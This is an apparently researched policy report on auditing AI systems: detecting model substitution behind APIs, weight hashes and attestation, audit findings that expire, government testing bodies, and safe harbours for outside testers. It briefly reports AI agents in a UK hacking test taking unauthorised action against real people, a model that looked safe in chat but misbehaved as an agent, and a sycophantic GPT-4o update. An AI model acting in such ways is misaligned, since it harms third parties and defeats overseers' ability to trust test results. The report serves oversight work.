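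A dishonest company can avoid detection in several ways. Cai and colleagues found that if a service answered only 20% of requests with a compressed copy of the model, the test flagged it hardly more often than an honest service. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model. Auditors can make this harder by writing fresh questions and sending them from ordinary customer accounts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a test that is better at detecting a mix of models, but it needs a full reference copy of the genuine model. For a closed model, the law would have to make the developer preserve one.

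Outsiders can watch for changes much more cheaply if a service reports the probability it gave each word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The method would cost about 14 cents a year per service at one OpenAI model's prices. When asked, two of the companies said they could not share details.

For services that don't reveal these probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes another method, which would cost about 52 cents a year for hourly checks. In a 23-day trial on 53 services, it found eight lasting changes. A public log directly confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for signs of model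 substitution in summaries of a model's reasoning, because many other methods need internal access or an honest provider.

At these prices, a regulator could monitor every major service. It would know from an alarm when to investigate, but not whether the change was harmful.

### Fingerprints and sealed hardware

An auditor can record exactly which weights it examined by calculating a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that identifies it. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can make another file with the same one. The company can commit to the audited version by publishing the hash, which doesn't reveal the weights. Anyone later given access to the file can check that it is the one the auditor examined.

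This takes very little computation, since a computer only has to read the file once. But it doesn't prove that the company uses that file to answer its customers.

A hash also covers only the data used to compute it. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded hashes of web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the data. For an AI system, a hash of the weights leaves out the instructions, filters and tools. The auditor would have to record those separately, and even then could not tell from a mismatch whether someone had corrected a spelling mistake or removed a safeguard.

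A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that the hashed weights produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. Cai and colleagues say this still takes a great deal of extra computing for large models.

Secure hardware offers a cheaper way to link a running system to the audited one. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. The hardware measures the software and weights loaded into this area and signs the result, a process called attestation. A customer's software can then check the signature and compare the measurement with the one from the audit.

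Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without this protection. The protection reduced total output by about 3% when the model handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% when it handled a single request. The largest models run across many chips, so the reduction could differ for them.

Attestation is the strongest of these methods against a company that wants to cheat, but it replaces trust in the AI company with trust in the chip's manufacturer. It covers instructions and filters only if they run inside the sealed area. The company could attest one server and send some customers to another, unless each customer's software checks the server it connects to. Either the company has to agree to attestation or the law has to require it.

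### The same model in a new setting

A model may behave differently than it did in the audit even if every weight matches. Jerry Kaplan trained versions of a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched off, the versions behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning switched on, even the version trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice.

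Companies often shorten or switch off a model's reasoning to save time and money. If a company did so after an audit, it could expose a problem that the auditor had no chance to see, and the hash of the weights would still match. The experiment used deliberately harmful training and only one small reasoning model, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it is reason enough for an auditor to test the settings that customers use or state which ones the finding doesn't cover.

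The same applies when a chatbot gets new powers. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which extra safety training made a model look well behaved in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved as an agent. If the company lets its tax assistant file returns as well as answer questions, an audit of the answers gives little assurance about the filing.

### Findings with an expiry date

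Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the system. If one of these changes materially, the finding should automatically lapse or drop to a lower status until somebody reviews it. Under a similar rule in aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must ask to amend its approval.

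They also suggest checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine slow-changing features, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would track whatever changes fastest, such as a service's outputs and settings.

Suppose the company updates its tax assistant every two weeks and is audited once a year, as large developers in Illinois will be from 2028. If the audit takes eight weeks and the company takes another four to publish the report, the assistant will have changed about six times by the time the report comes out. If each update had a 5% chance of making a given finding false, the finding would have a 26% chance of still being true after the year's 26 updates (0.95^26).

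Some findings would not go out of date. For example, a finding that the company tested every release last year would remain true whatever the company did next. The table shows how conditions might work for three other findings.

| Finding | Conditions | How to keep it current |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 tax answers are false | Same weights, instructions, settings, tax database and tax year | A new accuracy test after each update |
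| The filter blocks requests for help with hiding income | Same filter and same routes into the system | Automated test requests every hour |
| The safety committee can stop a release | Same powers and reporting lines | A yearly review, and another after any serious incident |

The accuracy test would need a new design, because a rule that allowed no errors in 300 answers would often fail even an assistant well within the limit. A sample of 3,000 answers with up to 20 errors allowed would be fairer. An assistant with a 0.5% error rate would pass about 92% of the time, while one at the 1% limit would pass less than 5% of the time. But checking 3,000 answers at two minutes each would take 100 hours every two weeks. The company would probably need an AI grader, and the auditor would have to check the grader too.

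Automated monitors should also report a separate score for each risk. In Jerry Kaplan's experiment, harmful training made a model more self-interested and more willing to help with dangerous requests, but a single score across all the questions would not have shown these changes.

An expiry date works only if somebody enforces it. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, skipped many of the yearly renewals it had promised.

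### Who decides that a change is material?

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, but if it is too high, the yearly certificate will remain valid after the system it describes has changed substantially.

The developer knows the most about each change but also has the most to gain from calling it minor. The EU's AI Act mostly lets providers that assess their own systems decide whether a change is minor. The GPT-4o episode shows that even an honest developer can misjudge a change. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be "fairly subtle", and afterwards concluded that there was no such thing as a small launch.

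Ideally, the law would define some changes as material in advance, such as new weights, a new tool that can spend money, or the removal of a safeguard. The developer would report every other change to the auditor, along with test results, and the auditor would decide whether the audit finding still held. Hashes and monitoring would help the auditor notice changes that the developer did not report. A regulator could settle disputes, since an auditor paid by the developer might be reluctant to suspend a finding.

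The rule should let developers fix something dangerous without waiting for permission. When OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's instructions that Sunday night, it made another unaudited change, but a two-week review would have left users with the flattering version for longer. A developer should be free to return to an audited version at once. It should also be free to make other emergency changes if it reports them within a day or two and the auditor reviews them afterwards.

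## What government testers and the public can check

A regulator that settles disputes between developers and auditors needs to understand the tests they disagree about. The United States, Britain and the EU all have public bodies with some of this expertise, but the bodies differ in size and in whether they can demand access to a model.

### The US testing centre

The main US government tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

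NIST's mission page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the centre the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These evaluations would not show whether a tax assistant gives true answers. The centre is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which fits poorly with the role of a neutral tester.

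No law establishes the centre, so a commerce secretary can change its mission, as Howard Lutnick did in June 2025. A House committee unanimously approved a bill in June 2026 that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the centre would need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

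The centre received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's real budget at about $15 million, including a loan from a government technology fund, and estimates that it would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. IFP also estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for about 28 people, with nothing left for computing. The centre describes its teams only as "small" on its careers page.

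CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which few private auditors get, so that its testers can measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses.

The centre hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since then, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

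In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

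The same story said the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. However, by early December the centre's NIST publication list included guidance on responding to incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, both issued under the new name. The models it names in its 2026 assessments are all Chinese (DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3), so the public learns much less from the centre about the models most Americans use. One possible reason is that American developers hand over their models voluntarily and might stop if the centre published embarrassing results about them.

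### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration also has a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable models before release, set up by a June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

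Thirty days would be much longer than the week or less that outside evaluators got with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the order only outlines the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported in August that the White House would not disclose what it contains, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

*The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework with selected companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote asking for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy gives the biggest companies an advantage.

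Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government's index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal communications. It refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

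The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but there seems to be much less reason to withhold what happens when a model does badly or who receives the results. Without knowing those terms, a customer learns almost nothing from a statement that a model "went through federal review". Because the scheme is voluntary, the model could have failed every test and still gone on sale.

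### Britain and the EU

The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of that of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share of total government spending.

| | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | "Small" teams, with no headcount on its careers page | More than 100 technical staff, by its own 2025 figure | More than 125 in all, by the Commission's 2025 figure |
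| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it |
| Main role | Testing and voluntary standards | Testing and research | Enforcing the AI Act |

The EU figure overstates the office's capacity to test, because it includes lawyers, economists and administrators. The office can hire outside experts to make up for this, but its own staff still have to judge their work.

AISI's size doesn't guarantee it access to models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had worked with Anthropic before, and the refusal reportedly caused concern within the British government. AISI had the expertise to test the model but, unlike the EU, no right to do so. The EU may itself be short of the expertise that testing requires.

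The two voluntary testers can do useful work when they have access to a model. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published results a week after its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, the testers gave the model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measured how far it got in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable US models reached it for about 20 of the 41.

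The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step route through it, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the whole route in one of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no human defenders, so the result is weak evidence about well-protected companies. The testers disclosed the number of attempts and the lack of defenders, so readers can take these limits into account themselves.

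Government testing has its own risks. AISI has disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A law that gives officials powerful models with the safeguards removed should therefore set security rules for the officials as well as the developers.

### Can a regulator judge tests it cannot run?

A regulator with no testers can learn a lot from an auditor's paperwork. It can check whether the auditor tested the version that customers use, chose the pass mark before seeing the results and drew a large enough sample. These checks require care more than technical skill. New York City's regulator missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found in the same published audits of hiring software.

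Paperwork won't show whether the questions were too easy or an AI grader marked false answers as true. Somebody has to repeat some of the work, though often not very much of it. Suppose an auditor reports that a tax assistant gives false answers at most 1% of the time. A regulator could check 150 randomly chosen answers, which would take five hours at two minutes each. If the auditor were right, the chance of finding five or more false answers would be at most about 2%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance would be about 87%.

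A small team could therefore catch large errors in many audits of accuracy, provided it had access to the system and somebody who knew tax law. Audits of dangerous abilities are harder to check. To recheck a finding about biological weapons, a regulator would need specialists, a secure place to work and a version of the model without its safeguards. Governments have one advantage over private auditors here, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified.

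Hiring the specialists is difficult. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to bring them into government for limited periods. This would help with staffing, but an official who expects to return to an AI company in two years has a conflict of interest much like a private auditor's.

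Testers also lack settled standards for judging one another's work. When the US centre asked for comments on NIST's guide to automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

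The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, on the grounds that safety claims "rely entirely" on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because the US and British governments also evaluate AI systems. But if officials don't publish their results, the public still has to rely on the companies.

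### What outsiders can do with a chat window

People outside government and the companies can check more than they might expect, as long as the claim concerns a product they can use.

| Who | What they can check | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A customer | Whether a particular answer is true, if there is somewhere to look it up | How often the system is wrong |
| A journalist | Whether a company's announcements match its published reports | Redacted evidence, and what staff are afraid to say |
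| An academic | Error rates on new questions, and changes over time | The internals of closed models, and models used only inside the company |

A customer who notices a chatbot's mistake can make a report of it more useful by saving the exact question, the answer and the date, because an academic or regulator who collects many such reports may find a pattern.

The tests of commercial Llama services and of the model behind Workado's detector showed that academics can go further at little cost. If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can also examine its internals, retrain it and remove its safeguards. An academic may therefore be able to check an open-weight Chinese model more thoroughly than a private auditor can check a closed American one.

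Terms of service hinder some of the most important tests. To find out whether a safeguard works, a researcher has to try to get past it, which many AI services forbid. The company can close the account of a researcher who tries, and the researcher may also worry about being sued. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on an account has good reason to be cautious.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop where participants called for "safe harbours", legal and technical protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections cover security testing, and that the law should also explicitly cover tests for problems such as bias and harmful outputs. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, pointed out that a researcher who finds a flaw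 in a model often doesn't know whom to tell, since the flaw may also affect every company that builds on the model.

A safe harbour would need limits. Someone who found a way to get instructions for a biological weapon from an AI system shouldn't be free to post the method online the same day. The safe harbour could protect only people who first report the flaw privately and give the company a set time to fix it, as software security researchers commonly do.

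Even with full legal protection, outsiders could not test models that a company uses only internally, such as the main one behind the attack on Hugging Face. The public depends on published reports for information about those models, and under the Illinois law the developer itself redacts and summarises these reports.

### What happened to TRUSTe's privacy seal

Most people will never read an audit report or test a model. They will probably learn about audits, if at all, from a label or a single sentence. The history of TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites from the late 1990s, shows that such labels can fail badly.

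Sites displayed the seal as evidence that an outside body had checked their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, compared sites with and without the seal, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for things like spam and unwanted software. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

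The comparison is a little unfair to TRUSTe, since the seal covered privacy and the ratings mostly measured other kinds of bad behaviour. A site could disclose in its privacy policy that it would send users a lot of email. But few visitors would have read the seal so narrowly, and readers could similarly take "complied with its safety framework" to mean "safe".

Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, meaning that the worst candidates are the keenest to apply. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while an obscure site that plans to abuse its customers' data gains a lot. If the certifier doesn't check carefully, the seal attracts the sites that most need it to win customers' trust.

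An example with invented numbers shows how careful the certifier has to be. Suppose that, of 1,000 websites, 950 are trustworthy and 50 are not, and that 10% of the trustworthy sites and 30% of the untrustworthy ones apply for a seal.

| | Untrustworthy sites among those with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier accepts everyone | 15 of 110 (14%) | 35 of 890 (4%) |
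| The certifier rejects 80% of untrustworthy applicants | 3 of 98 (3%) | 47 of 902 (5%) |

Because untrustworthy sites are three times as likely to apply as trustworthy ones, the certifier has to reject more than two-thirds of them before its seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy. It also loses a fee each time it rejects an applicant.

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified its clients every year, but the Federal Trade Commission found in 2014 that it had skipped this more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The company agreed to pay $200,000. Someone who saw the seal on a website couldn't tell whether the last review was a month or three years old.

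Mandatory audits avoid part of this problem because, if every large developer must have one, the audited companies aren't a self-selected group. A voluntary AI seal or an optional premium grade would have the full problem. Making audits compulsory also doesn't prevent careless checks or missed renewals. A public register listing the date of each audit and the exact version it covered would at least let customers spot an expired audit, which TRUSTe's customers could not easily do.

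### Do labels help people judge AI?

In a 2025 Gallup survey, most Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, and fewer chose the government or the companies themselves. Opinions may have changed since then, after the incidents of 2026 and the arguments over evaluators' ties to the industry. Gallup also asked about independent experts in general, and people might feel differently about a firm that the developer had picked and paid.

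There is less evidence on how labels affect people. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. A certification label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high.

That is encouraging only if the labelled systems deserve the trust. A label that raises trust in good and bad systems alike doesn't improve people's judgement, and TRUSTe's seal may well have had that effect. A better experiment would show people audit summaries of systems that the researchers already knew to be sound or unsound, and measure how often people picked the sound ones. There is little evidence of this kind for AI labels, and even less for summaries of safety audits.

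Illinois has time to fill some of this gap before its first audit summaries appear in 2028. Researchers could show a few hundred people the sentence "An independent auditor found that the company substantially complied with its safety framework", then ask whether the auditor had found the company's AI safe. If many said yes, the state could suggest wording that also states what the auditor did not examine.
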